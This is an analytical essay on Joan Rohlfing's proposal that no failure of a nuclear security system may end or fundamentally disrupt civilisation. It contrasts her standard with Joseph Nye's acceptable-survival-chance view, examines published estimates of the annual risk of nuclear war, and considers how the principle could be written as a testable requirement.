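# Existential security as a design standard: building security systems whose failure civilisation can survive

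## The proposal and the meaning of existential security

The existential security design standard is a proposed requirement that no failure of a security system may end civilisation or fundamentally disrupt it for years, decades or centuries. Security systems are the weapons, institutions, rules and people through which states try to prevent a grave harm. Joan Rohlfing proposed the standard in 2023, when she was president and chief operating officer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation in Washington that works on nuclear and biological dangers. She directed it at nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Defenders of deterrence usually require only that the probability of catastrophe stay low enough, however severe a failure would be. A system that would very rarely fail, but would end civilisation if it did,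 could meet their requirement but not Rohlfing's.

### How nuclear deterrence works

When strategists worked out the theory around 1950, nobody had a technical defence against nuclear weapons, so they tried to influence the attacker's calculation instead. A government considering a nuclear attack weighs the gain, G, against the loss from retaliation, L, multiplied by the probability of retaliation, p. The attack is not worthwhile if pL is greater than G. Nuclear retaliation could destroy a country, so L is enormous and p can be far below one. If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, any chance of retaliation above one per cent should deter a government that calculates in this way.

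The value of p depends on whether the defender's forces can survive a first strike and whether the attacker believes the defender's leader would order retaliation. The second condition is harder to meet, because retaliation cannot undo the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) adds that a state has to convey its resolve even at stages of a conflict when the threat to it is not yet existential. Extended deterrence, in which one state promises nuclear retaliation on behalf of another, is even harder to make believable. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, West Germany, Japan, South Korea and several other countries considered or began nuclear programmes, and the United States tried to dissuade them mainly with such promises.

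A credible threat takes a great deal of machinery and rehearsal in practice, and Rohlfing's argument begins there. In *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global*, Rohlfing (2021) treated deterrence as a system that people engineered for particular conditions. (The conference, held in London that October, is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) The designers assumed two nuclear powers, slow bombers, rational leaders with accurate information, and components that would never fail. Today's system has thousands of weapons on hundreds of missiles, a complex command system, and hundreds of thousands of people to run it.

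Rohlfing classed deterrence as a fail-deadly system, meaning one that causes grave harm when it breaks. A fail-safe system instead goes to a harmless state, as a train does when its brakes clamp shut after the air pressure drops. She named four ways in which deterrence could break. First, a person or a component could fail by accident. She counted dozens of past accidents with nuclear forces and credited luck that none had produced a nuclear explosion. Second, terrorists could set off a weapon, which she thought unlikely to disrupt civilisation in itself but capable of starting a larger exchange. Third, a leader could act irrationally. Fourth, a leader could miscalculate because of bad information, which she considered the most likely failure. As evidence she cited a 2013 US Department of Defense study that found no comprehensive technical approach to protecting American military systems,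 including nuclear ones, against cyberattack.

She also estimated the chance of a global catastrophic nuclear event, by which she meant a significant exchange with severe and lasting consequences worldwide, at about half a per cent a year. She put the chance over the 79 years then left in the century at 40 per cent. That is roughly the sum of the yearly figures, but for an event that can happen only once they should be compounded, which gives about 33 per cent. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the design standard does not depend on it, because the standard concerns what a failure can do, however often failures happen.

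### From the 2021 talk to the 2023 essay

Rohlfing had already made the proposal in rough form in her London talk, where she asked for a system "that doesn't have a catastrophic failure mode". When the moderator pressed her to describe it, she said that "if a part of it doesn't work, it can't trigger civilizational disruption", and called this "the design principle". The abstract of the talk, Rohlfing's *Beyond the precipice* (2021), likewise describes a paradigm that cannot cause a civilisational catastrophe if it fails. Wiblin (2022) brought the idea to a wider audience on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, with a condensed version of the talk and an interview with Rohlfing recorded on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

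The developed version appeared in 2023 in a symposium on nuclear ethics in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joan Rohlfing on "The Myth of 'Just' Nuclear Deterrence"* lists Joseph Nye, Scott Sagan, Sharon Weiner and Rohlfing as the four contributors. Nye, a political scientist, argued in the lead essay that deterrence can be morally acceptable under conditions that include keeping the risk of nuclear war low. He started from a duty to give future generations roughly equal access to important values, including equal chances of survival.

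In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing accepted the duty but rejected the conclusion, for two reasons. First, she argued that nuclear-armed states do not and cannot meet Nye's conditions, because a credible threat obliges them to routinely plan and rehearse the launch of nuclear weapons, and because the world has moved from two nuclear powers to nine, with some thirteen thousand weapons between them. This empirical objection would no longer apply if deterrence were run well enough. Second, even if states followed every one of Nye's maxims and the risk really were low, humanity would still live under a system whose failure could destroy it. Only this second argument leads to the design standard, and it separates her from critics who simply think deterrence is too dangerous at present.

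Her position hardened between the two texts. In London she had wanted a security system that "gives us a chance to survive". In the essay she treated that as too little, writing that we owe the future a system that prevents global catastrophe, "not just one that gives humanity a chance of survival".

One of the essay's supporting arguments is weaker than the rest. In a note, Rohlfing adopts the systems theorist Donella Meadows's rule that one should infer a system's purpose from its behaviour and disregard its stated goals. She concludes that the deterrence system's purpose is to threaten mass destruction, not to provide security. But the system's behaviour since 1945 also includes nearly eight decades without nuclear use in war, and there is no reason under Meadows's rule to ignore them. The design standard does not depend on this inference, because it concerns what a system could do when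 it fails, whatever its purpose.

### The wording

In the central sentence, Rohlfing sets one rule for any new nuclear security system: "the consequences of system failure cannot threaten to end or fundamentally disrupt civilization". Rohlfing then measures the disruption "by years, decades, or centuries", but each phrase is partly open to interpretation.

The essay does not define "system failure". On a narrow reading, the term covers only malfunctions, such as a false alarm, a broken component or a missile launched by mistake. That would exclude a leader's deliberate order to launch a nuclear strike, as well as retaliation after an attack, which is what the system was built to do. These are the worst cases, and Rohlfing clearly means to include them, because she lists deliberate use among the pathways to disaster alongside mistakes, misperceptions and cyberattacks. Failure therefore has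 to mean any event in which the system does not prevent the harm it exists to prevent, or itself causes grave harm, whether by decision, accident or error. The essay's 2023 wording also covers the failure of a whole system, whereas the 2021 talk referred to the failure of "a part". The difference matters because a system with redundancy can survive the loss of any one part, as an aircraft survives the loss of one engine, and still be lethal when everything fails at once.

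"Cannot threaten" can be an instruction to designers, like a building code's rule that a door cannot open inwards, or a claim about what is physically possible. The difference matters when someone has to certify a system, because designers can follow an instruction as well as anyone knows how, but a claim of impossibility has to be shown to be true. The word "threaten" also makes the principle stricter, since a failure with a one in ten chance of bringing civilisation down would threaten it even if civilisation survived. A system must therefore be judged by the range of what its failure might do, and a lucky outcome does not count in its favour.

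Rohlfing gives no measure of how much harm would "fundamentally disrupt" civilisation, but her examples suggest a range. She calls the supply failures of the COVID-19 pandemic, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days and the closure of Ukraine's Black Sea ports "small indicators" of what a nuclear war could do, which puts them below the threshold. In London she judged that even if a country secretly built one, two or five bombs, that would be unlikely to disrupt civilisation. At the other extreme, she described a war that returned humanity to conditions before the Industrial Revolution, with no guarantee of recovery. A regional war between India and Pakistan with a hundred nuclear weapons falls between these cases. According to a study she cited, it would threaten more than two billion people with famine. She called such a war very serious but did not say whether it would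 fundamentally disrupt civilisation.

Her own organisation has since cast some doubt on her judgement about five bombs. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) warn that using a single nuclear weapon could set off cascading disruption across markets, supply chains and digital networks. A white paper on cascading disasters on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website makes a similar claim about a "limited" exchange, which it says could send food prices soaring and collapse water and power systems far from any blast. Such cascades need not amount to fundamental disruption, but they make it unsafe to judge a failure's severity by the number of weapons.

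"By years, decades, or centuries" is odd English, and the choice of preposition affects the meaning. Disrupting civilisation *for* ten years means keeping it in disorder that long, while setting it back *by* ten years means losing ten years of progress, which could happen in an afternoon or over a generation. On either reading, including "years" could make the standard too strict. The pandemic disrupted trade, schooling and government for years, and nobody would want a standard that every security system fails because it might cause something on that scale. The word "fundamentally" has to exclude such cases, but it is the vaguest word in the sentence. Perhaps for this reason, the essay's abstract states the principle without a time clause.

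### Two tensions in the essay

The principle uses the word "cannot", but in the conclusion Rohlfing writes that a just system would provide "a high probability of existential security". If the remaining probability is a chance that the system fails and destroys civilisation, her standard is a stricter version of Nye's. Elsewhere she seems to rule this out. She asks whether any level of man-made existential risk is acceptable, implying that none is, and she tells Nye that she wants no risk of civilisation's collapse rather than "the absence of all risk". The essay's last lines return to the structural idea of a system that may fail but "would not fail catastrophically for humanity". This version is the one worth testing because it differs in kind from the position she is attacking.

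The second tension concerns use. Rohlfing allows that a nuclear strategy might aim to ensure that weapons are never used, or that any use is "so limited" that it would not set civilisation back. On its own, the second option would permit a small arsenal, as long as any damage it could do was survivable. Yet she also argues for a legal prohibition on possessing, deploying or using any nuclear weapons, with strict controls on the technology behind them.

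She offers the parts of an answer but does not put them together. Her case for the ban rests largely on just war principles: nuclear weapons harm the innocent indiscriminately and out of proportion to any military aim. That objection applies even to a single bomb that civilisation would survive. She also doubts that a limited exchange would stay limited, and finds little evidence that it would. Her remark in London about one to five illicit bombs suggests another reading of the limited-use clause, in which civilisation could survive the failure of a ban if a state cheated, built a few weapons and used them. This reading makes the essay consistent. It also shows that the design standard does not by itself require a ban, since someone who accepts the standard but rejects the just war argument could look for a small arsenal that meets it.

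### Other meanings of existential security

Others used the phrase "existential security" before Rohlfing did, and most of them mean something different by it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, trace this concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work in the early 2000s. The philosopher Toby Ord built on it in *The Precipice* (2020), which Rohlfing cites. *Existential security*, an entry in the EA Forum's online topic guide, summarises Ord's sense of the phrase as a stable state of negligible existential risk. Humanity would reach this state by first reducing the most pressing risks and then virtually eliminating future ones. It would then spend a long period reflecting on what to do with the future, and finally realise its potential.

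Ord's term describes a condition of the world, while the design standard is a requirement on one system, so either can be met without the other. States could replace deterrence with a system whose every failure is survivable and remain exposed to an engineered pandemic. Nuclear war might also become so improbable that total existential risk was negligible, even though the arsenals would still destroy civilisation if used. The two also cover different harms. A war that wrecked civilisation for eighty years but left it able to recover would violate Rohlfing's standard, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense because the loss would not be permanent.

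Ord's sense of the term could resolve the first tension. If "existential security" in Rohlfing's conclusion means a condition of the world, then her high probability applies to that condition, which depends on many dangers besides nuclear weapons, and her "cannot" applies only to the nuclear system. The essay does not confirm that she meant this. Even so, accounts of Ord also mix low probability with impossibility. The EA Forum entry defines existential security by negligible risk and a few lines later describes it as making eventual failure impossible.

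Nathan Sears, whom Rohlfing also cites, used the phrase for a way of organising security policy. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020), published in the journal *Global Policy*, starts from threats that originate in human agency and whose effects could range from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. National security protects the state, but Sears proposes a framework that protects humankind and treats its survival as the core value. Nation states and global political institutions provide this protection by planning across generations and using means including mutual restraint and resilience. The framework specifies whose survival counts and who is responsible for it, but it contains no test for judging a particular arrangement.

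Hobson and Corry count Sears's article among the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they see a danger in it. Sears drew on a theory of security in which naming something as a threat to survival serves to justify exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry argue that applying this logic to the planet instead of the state could give a global security elite licence to pursue its own interests in humanity's name. The design standard is less open to this objection than Sears's framework because it limits what the protective system itself may be capable of doing. The objection still partly applies, because whoever enforces a worldwide prohibition needs intrusive powers, and the abuse of those powers would also be a failure of the system.

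Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, is closest to Rohlfing in subject. He too applies the idea to nuclear weapons, as a rival to national security, and he values the survival of advanced civilisation as well as that of the species. He mainly asks why states cling to deterrence when it endangers their own existence. His answer is that nuclear weapons have become part of how these states see themselves, so disarmament threatens their identity even where it would make them physically safer. He proposes a common security order, in which great powers seek safety with their adversaries rather than against them.

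His standard is stricter than Rohlfing's in one respect, because he holds that existential security is incompatible with the uncertainty about human survival that deterrence creates. But he shares her second difficulty. He writes that existential security probably requires the abolition of nuclear weapons, but later grants that deep arms control could be enough if it reduced the threat that a major nuclear winter poses to civilisation. (Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun, and it would cause harvests to fail.) Both writers want no nuclear weapons, but a criterion based on the fate of civilisation could still allow a few.

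The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used "existential security" in an unrelated sense, to mean people's feeling that their survival is safe enough to take for granted. He connected this feeling with declining religious belief and changing values.

### Later statements of the principle

NTI added the principle to its programme in April 2025. *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* (Jaworek, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) calls for work on an alternative security architecture, including research into the political, institutional, legal and technological requirements for "a system where the consequences of failure ...". In the foreword, Rohlfing and Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive, write that the present system "can fail catastrophically". NTI's blog post on the paper, *From Risk to Resilience*, calls deterrence a gamble and calls for an alternative that does not rely on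 the threat of annihilation.

The 2025 wording is looser than the 2023 wording. Read strictly, "not existential" would allow a failure that ruined civilisation for a century before it recovered, which the earlier sentence forbids. The phrase is probably not meant that strictly, since the paper uses "existential" freely elsewhere. The paper also describes its goal as a more resilient and stable system in which nuclear risks are "greatly reduced". This returns to the language of probability, which Rohlfing had set her principle against two years earlier.

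Jaworek and colleagues leave the detailed design of the new order to further work. That work would also include a fresh look at the global effects of nuclear use, on which NTI has made some progress with a study of economic fallout by Stoutland and colleagues that October. The April paper appears to be the latest restatement of the principle, and it does not include a way for an inspector, a government or a critic to tell whether a system complies.

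## The rival standard: an acceptable chance of survival

Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, holds that no available policy can remove the danger of nuclear war and that the moral task is to lower it. His duty to later generations, which Rohlfing accepts, covers values that include life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. People must be alive to enjoy these, so the duty requires a high chance of survival. It does not require eliminating all risk, because later generations also need liberty, and a generation that surrendered its own to make nuclear war slightly less likely would fail them too.

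Nye's standard is a survival-chance standard, meaning that it limits only the probability of catastrophe. He reaches it without adding up the interests of everyone who might live in the coming centuries. He doubts that anyone could know that sum, or what people will value eight thousand years from now. He therefore doesn't have to accept that a tiny risk to trillions of future people outweighs everything else, but he also gives up one obvious way to work out how much risk is too much.

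Nye also counts the benefits of deterrence. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball. If the leaders of August 1914 had seen the Europe of 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed, they might not have gone to war. Nuclear-armed leaders can foresee such an outcome, and Nye thinks this has contributed to the longest period without a great-power war in the four centuries of the modern state system. If he is right, giving up deterrence could raise the risk of a conventional war on the scale of the First World War. But this foresight can fail. Nye also concedes that nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use, while weapons that are easy to use make war more likely. He calls this the usability paradox, and because of it he accepts deterrence only conditionally.

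### The conditions for just deterrence

Nye takes three conditions from the just war tradition: a just and proportionate cause, limits on means, and prudent attention to all the consequences. He derives five maxims from them. States should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and minimise harm to innocent people. They should also reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and rely less on nuclear weapons over time. He remarks that a bomb in the basement carries less risk than bombs on the front lines.

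Nye adds ten practical principles for avoiding nuclear war, first set out in his 1986 book. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan says they make it more acceptable to accept deterrence conditionally. The list begins with a credible nuclear deterrent and ends with less reliance on it. Most of the others would make war less likely, through stronger conventional forces, better communication between adversaries, crisis management, arms control and measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nye also wants crisis stability, where neither side has a reason to strike first. In Korea, for example, he would respond to the North's growing arsenal by keeping American troops in the South, but he opposes bringing back tactical nuclear weapons.

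Two of Nye's principles concern how bad a failure would be. He wants procedures for ending a war that has already started, and his fourth principle is to "reduce the impact of inevitable accidents". Nye comes closest to Rohlfing here, since he expects failures and wants them to do less harm, but he sets no limit on that harm. A government could follow the fourth principle by halving the damage an accident could do, even if the remaining damage could still end civilisation.

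### How high a chance

Rohlfing describes Nye as offering "a chance of survival", but Nye's phrase in his 2023 essay is "a high chance of survival". Nye's change of wording may explain part of the mismatch. In an earlier version of his argument, The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), he wrote that we owe future generations "equal chances of survival", and Rohlfing attributes that phrase to him.

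The two formulas differ because equal chances of survival could all be poor. If every generation faced a one in three risk of nuclear war in its lifetime, their chances would be equal but would fall below the minimum that a high chance implies. Nye gives only one figure for that minimum. After citing a calculation that puts the probability of nuclear war for all time at five per cent, he writes that "we can live moral lives with that probability". On this evidence he would accept a 95 per cent chance that nuclear war never happens, which is far higher than the bare chance that Rohlfing's phrase suggests.

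Her main objection still holds after the correction, because a failure could destroy civilisation even if the risk were five per cent for all time. The phrase misrepresents how much safety Nye wants, but it correctly identifies the kind of requirement he makes.

### The arithmetic of survival

A survival-chance standard needs a way of turning yearly risks into a long-term figure. Let h₁ be the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on. The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through T years is the product

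S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

For small rates, this is close to e raised to the power of minus their sum. So the chance of survival shrinks towards zero if the sum of the yearly rates grows without limit, but stays above zero for ever if the sum is finite and no single year brings certain catastrophe.

In the talk that Wiblin published, Rohlfing estimated the risk of catastrophe at half a per cent a year. Her figure of 40 per cent over 79 years is roughly the sum of the yearly risks, and it implies a 60 per cent chance of survival. Compounding the same yearly risk gives a 67 per cent chance of survival, and the yearly risk would have to be about 0.64 per cent to bring that down to 60. Adding the yearly risks is a fair approximation over a decade or two, but at her rate it gives a probability above 100 per cent after more than two centuries.

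Nye miscalculates how risk accumulates over a longer period. Setting out the argument that nuclear war is inevitable, he writes that a one per cent chance in forty years becomes 99 per cent after eight thousand years. Eight thousand years contain two hundred periods of forty years, and 0.99 to the power of 200 is 0.134, so the chance is about 87 per cent. It would take more than eighteen thousand years to reach 99 per cent. In the same passage he reports the complaint that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true of the yearly risk, but if it started at one per cent, the risks for all years would add up to only two per cent, and the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 98 per cent.

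The calculation that Nye finds tolerable works the same way. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, supposed in 1985 that the probability of nuclear war was one per cent in the first year and fell each year to 80 per cent of its previous value. These yearly probabilities add up to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.05, which is Garwin's total of five per cent. Exact compounding gives 4.9 per cent, so his figure is correct.

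Garwin's series requires the yearly risk to fall steeply as well as steadily. If the risk were instead 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on, it would halve over the first century and eventually approach zero. But the chance of surviving T years would be 99 ÷ (99 + T), which is one half after 99 years, one tenth after 891 years, and nearly zero in the long run. Under Garwin's assumption, by contrast, the yearly risk falls to a thousandth of its starting value in 31 years, and almost nine tenths of the total danger comes in the first decade.

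The world has had time to try reducing the risk this way. If the annual risk had been one per cent in 1985 and had fallen on Garwin's schedule, it would have been about one in 300,000 by 2021. Most estimates for that period are hundreds or thousands of times higher. Citing the series again in 2023, with one per cent as that year's risk, starts the schedule over, and each new start adds almost another five per cent to the total risk.

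Nye's account of deterrence also raises doubt about whether the hazard rate can keep falling. If deterrence requires some minimum prospect of use, the hazard rate may have a minimum too, and any fixed minimum, however small, makes its sum over time infinite. This inference has a gap, because deterrence requires only that retaliation be reasonably likely if somebody attacks. Two states could keep submarines that were almost certain to retaliate while their relations became so good that neither ever considered attacking. But the risk of accidents and false alarms would remain for as long as the forces stayed ready to fire.

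Rohlfing also sees a political obstacle. Governments have rejected deep cuts, no-first-use pledges and longer launch times because each seemed to weaken the threat. Nye's answer has to be his last principle, reducing reliance on nuclear weapons over time. If states followed it far enough to make the sum finite, they would probably no longer have deterrence as it exists now. He calls abolition a worthy long-term goal, so he and Rohlfing may be closer over the very long run than their exchange suggests.

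Nye could also reply that nobody needs a guarantee for all time, and that people eight thousand years from now may have more urgent concerns. The standard would then need a stated period. Keeping the total risk below five per cent requires a constant hazard rate below about one in two thousand a year over one century, or one in twenty thousand a year over a thousand years. Rohlfing's figure of half a per cent a year is about ten times the limit for even the shorter period.

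### Loaded dice

The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty, and he was wrong. Nye objects that the inevitability argument treats history as a series of coin flips, which do not affect each other. He compares human affairs to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks the probability of war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders into greater care.

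This is a good objection to assuming the same hazard rate every year, but the product rule still holds. It does not require the years to be independent, because each year's hazard rate is already conditional on what happened in earlier years, including survival. Suppose the chance of war in 1962 was one in three, the lower end of the range that President Kennedy reportedly gave, and what leaders learned from the crisis cut it to one in a thousand in 1963. The chance of surviving both years would still be only 2/3 × 999/1000, or just under 67 per cent, because a safer 1963 does not reduce the risk already run in 1962.

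Dependence can also increase the risk. Nye hopes that a limited accidental war would prompt governments to take precautions. Rohlfing fears that if Russia broke the long taboo on nuclear use, further use would become more likely. The loaded-dice image gives no reason to expect one effect over the other.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also helps Nye's case somewhat. Suppose an analyst thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or two per cent a year, and constant in either case. Survival over a century is certain at the zero rate and has a probability of about 13 per cent at the higher one, so the overall chance is 57 per cent. Compounding the average rate of one per cent would wrongly give 37 per cent. Each peaceful year is evidence for the zero rate, and after a century of peace the analyst's estimate of the hazard rate would have fallen to about 0.2 per cent. Long forecasts that compound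 a single best guess therefore tend to overstate the danger.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, still uses a constant rate for future risk, because nobody knows when the next especially dangerous month will come. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, he agrees that past risk varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence.

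Scouras, the study's editor, is less comfortable with this. In the closing chapter, *Reflections*, Scouras calls projections beyond about a decade inherently suspect and thinks it improbable that the risk will never decline. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, since a constant rate is a usable summary of the next few decades but a poor basis for claims about the next eight thousand years. But Scouras's doubt does not show that the long-run risk is small, because a declining rate can still have an infinite sum.

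### Estimating the hazard rate

There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (Hellman, 2008) instead borrows a method that engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. They break a disaster into a chain of smaller failures, estimate the probability of each from whatever data exist, and multiply the probabilities. Hellman's example is Concorde, which looked like the safest airliner in the world because it had no fatal accidents before July 2000, even though its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners. More than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a tyre failure that led to a punctured tank.

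Hellman applied the method only to crises over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports that he put the rate of events that could start such a crisis at six per cent a year. He gave each event a 33 per cent chance of becoming a major crisis, and each major crisis a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplied together, these give roughly 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. Hellman compared the danger from a failure of deterrence to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a catastrophic failure rate below 0.0001 per cent a year. That implies about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, lower than the first range, presumably because a first use need not become a full-scale war. He regarded the result as a lower bound because he had left out every other route to war.

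By 2021 he preferred a rougher argument with fewer numbers to guess. A rate of ten per cent a year is too high, because the world would have had only about one chance in a thousand of lasting 66 years. He considers 0.1 per cent too low, because it implies that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before destruction became likely. One major crisis every 66 years would mean fifteen in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore puts the rate near one per cent a year, with a range from a third of a per cent to three per cent.

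The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and two of the people who managed it disagreed widely. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) gives both estimates. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. With one crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's figures imply an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent and Bundy's implies about 0.015 per cent. On Bundy's figure, the chance that at least one of fifteen crises ends in nuclear war is 14 per cent. Hellman can point out that Bundy wrote before the discovery of Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba and nuclear torpedoes at sea, which is a good reason to think one in a hundred is too low, though it doesn't show by how much.

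Sixty-six years without a major nuclear war cannot settle whether the annual hazard rate is one per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of such a record is about 52 per cent at the higher rate and 94 per cent at the lower, so the record favours the lower rate by less than two to one.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models only one path, but in more detail. It estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would have to occur. A sensor raises a false alarm; either a second sensor seems to confirm it or a crisis makes officers less cautious; the alarm reaches the leader; and the leader orders a launch before anyone finds the mistake. Between 1977 and 1983, American warning staff held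 between 43 and 255 conferences a year on possible missile launches, and in some years two alarms reached the next level. The model combines these counts with ranges of values for the steps whose likelihood is unknown, in 10,000 simulations.

The mean estimate was two per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the bottom of the interval to 0.001 per cent. The least certain step is the leader's decision. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in Russia in 1995, and he did not launch. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then update on the observed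 cases. With one case and no launch, this method gives an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch. They acknowledge that their approach is weakest here. They also tested the model against history, but 37 years without such a war is evidence only against rates above eight per cent a year.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Keeping each side's forces off alert half the time would lower it to 0.5 per cent. These results support Nye's belief that good choices can lower the hazard rate. But Garwin's schedule requires a cut of two thirds every five years, for ever, and countries can't keep achieving that by moving submarines.

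Surveys of experts have not produced better agreement. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from zero to 100 per cent, with a mean of 29. No attack occurred in that decade, which disproves only the answers of 100 per cent. Scouras objects that the survey did not record the experts' assumptions or reasoning, and that no single person is an expert on everything the question involves.

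The Johns Hopkins study examined four ways of estimating the likelihood of nuclear war: historical cases, expert judgement, engineering risk analysis and the theory of complex systems. Scouras concludes that each has something to offer but none is sufficient alone. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report for the US Department of Defense, reached a similar view. Nuclear wars are too rare to provide much direct evidence of their probability, and the possible routes to one are numerous and depend on each other. The National Academies also warn that analysts who leave out whole classes of scenarios will underestimate the risk.

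The table shows how far the published ranges extend when each rate stays constant for a century.

| Estimate | Event | Rate per year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Failure of deterrence through a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Major nuclear war from any cause | 0.33–3% | 28–95% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war through a false alarm | 0.02–7% | 2–99.9% |

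Whether such uncertainty matters depends on the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* includes a calculation based on a criterion from a 1957 report on accidental detonations by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The resulting limit is 0.5 per cent a year for nuclear terrorism, but only about 0.0005 per cent, or once in 200,000 years, for full-scale nuclear war. Every rate in the table is above that second limit, so deterrence fails the test even if the estimates are badly wrong. If Nye's standard is read as a limit of five per cent a century, nobody can yet say with confidence whether deterrence meets it. That limit allows a constant rate of about 0.05 per cent a year, which is inside two of the table's three ranges, and Bundy's figure would pass.

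The estimates also concern different events, and none of them is the end of civilisation. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for convenience, while admitting that a war could stay limited. Scouras notes that some nuclear wars would kill ten thousand people or fewer and others a billion or more. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* accepts that nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but denies that it is an existential risk. To find the chance that civilisation survives, an analyst would have to multiply the yearly rate of failure by the probability that a failure is severe enough to end or fundamentally disrupt civilisation. If deterrence failed at a rate of one per cent a year and one failure in ten were that severe, the rate of catastrophe would be 0.1 per cent a year. Nye's standard can be met by making failures either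 rarer or less likely to be that severe, whereas Rohlfing's can be met only by making them less likely to be that severe.

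## Writing the principle as a requirement that can be tested

A designer could adopt Rohlfing's principle as an aim tomorrow, but an inspector could not yet use it to pass or fail a system. The inspector needs a damage threshold, meaning the level and duration of harm that no failure may exceed, and a rule for applying it. The rule can take three forms:

- A probability limit caps the chance that damage exceeds the threshold within a stated number of years.
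- A damage limit forbids any credible failure to do damage above the threshold.
- A conditional limit caps conditional severity, which is the probability that a failure, once it happens, does damage above the threshold.

The survival-chance standard is a probability limit. Aviation regulators use probability, damage and conditional limits, sometimes for the same aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners under eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* (1964), federal regulations whose main section on system failures it rewrote in 2024. For most systems, the manufacturer must show that each catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which is a probability limit. The damage limit for brakes is that no single failure may more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the conditional limit for jammed flight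 controls. Engineers assume that the jam has happened, and the combined probability of any further failures that could prevent a safe landing must then be 1/1000 or less.

According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, brakes can fail in such varied circumstances that nobody can determine how often it will happen or how it will end. The brake rule therefore limits the effect of a failure. The FAA similarly prescribes design features for some evacuation equipment because it cannot work out the probability of every kind of evacuation. This reasoning is relevant to nuclear weapons because estimates of the risk of nuclear war are at least as uncertain, with published rates that differ more than a hundredfold.

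### Why "cannot" needs a number

If "cannot" is taken literally, no security system could meet the requirement. A world without nuclear weapons would still contain people who know how to build them, and an agency that enforced a ban might one day come under the control of someone who wanted to abuse its powers. A government could not use such a test to choose between systems, because every system would fail it.

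Physics makes a few outcomes impossible, such as eleven nuclear explosions from an arsenal of ten warheads. A damage limit based on such a physical maximum comes closest to Rohlfing's wording. But the damage also depends on what burns, how other states respond and whether trade and food supplies hold up. Deciding which of those possibilities are credible means judging how probable they are.

US regulators make this judgement openly in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), the rule for a proposed underground nuclear waste repository. The applicant must leave out any event with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening each year. The FAA lets a manufacturer disregard a single failure if it is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. Where designers cannot clearly divide failures into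 credible and incredible, they need a conditional limit with a stated percentage.

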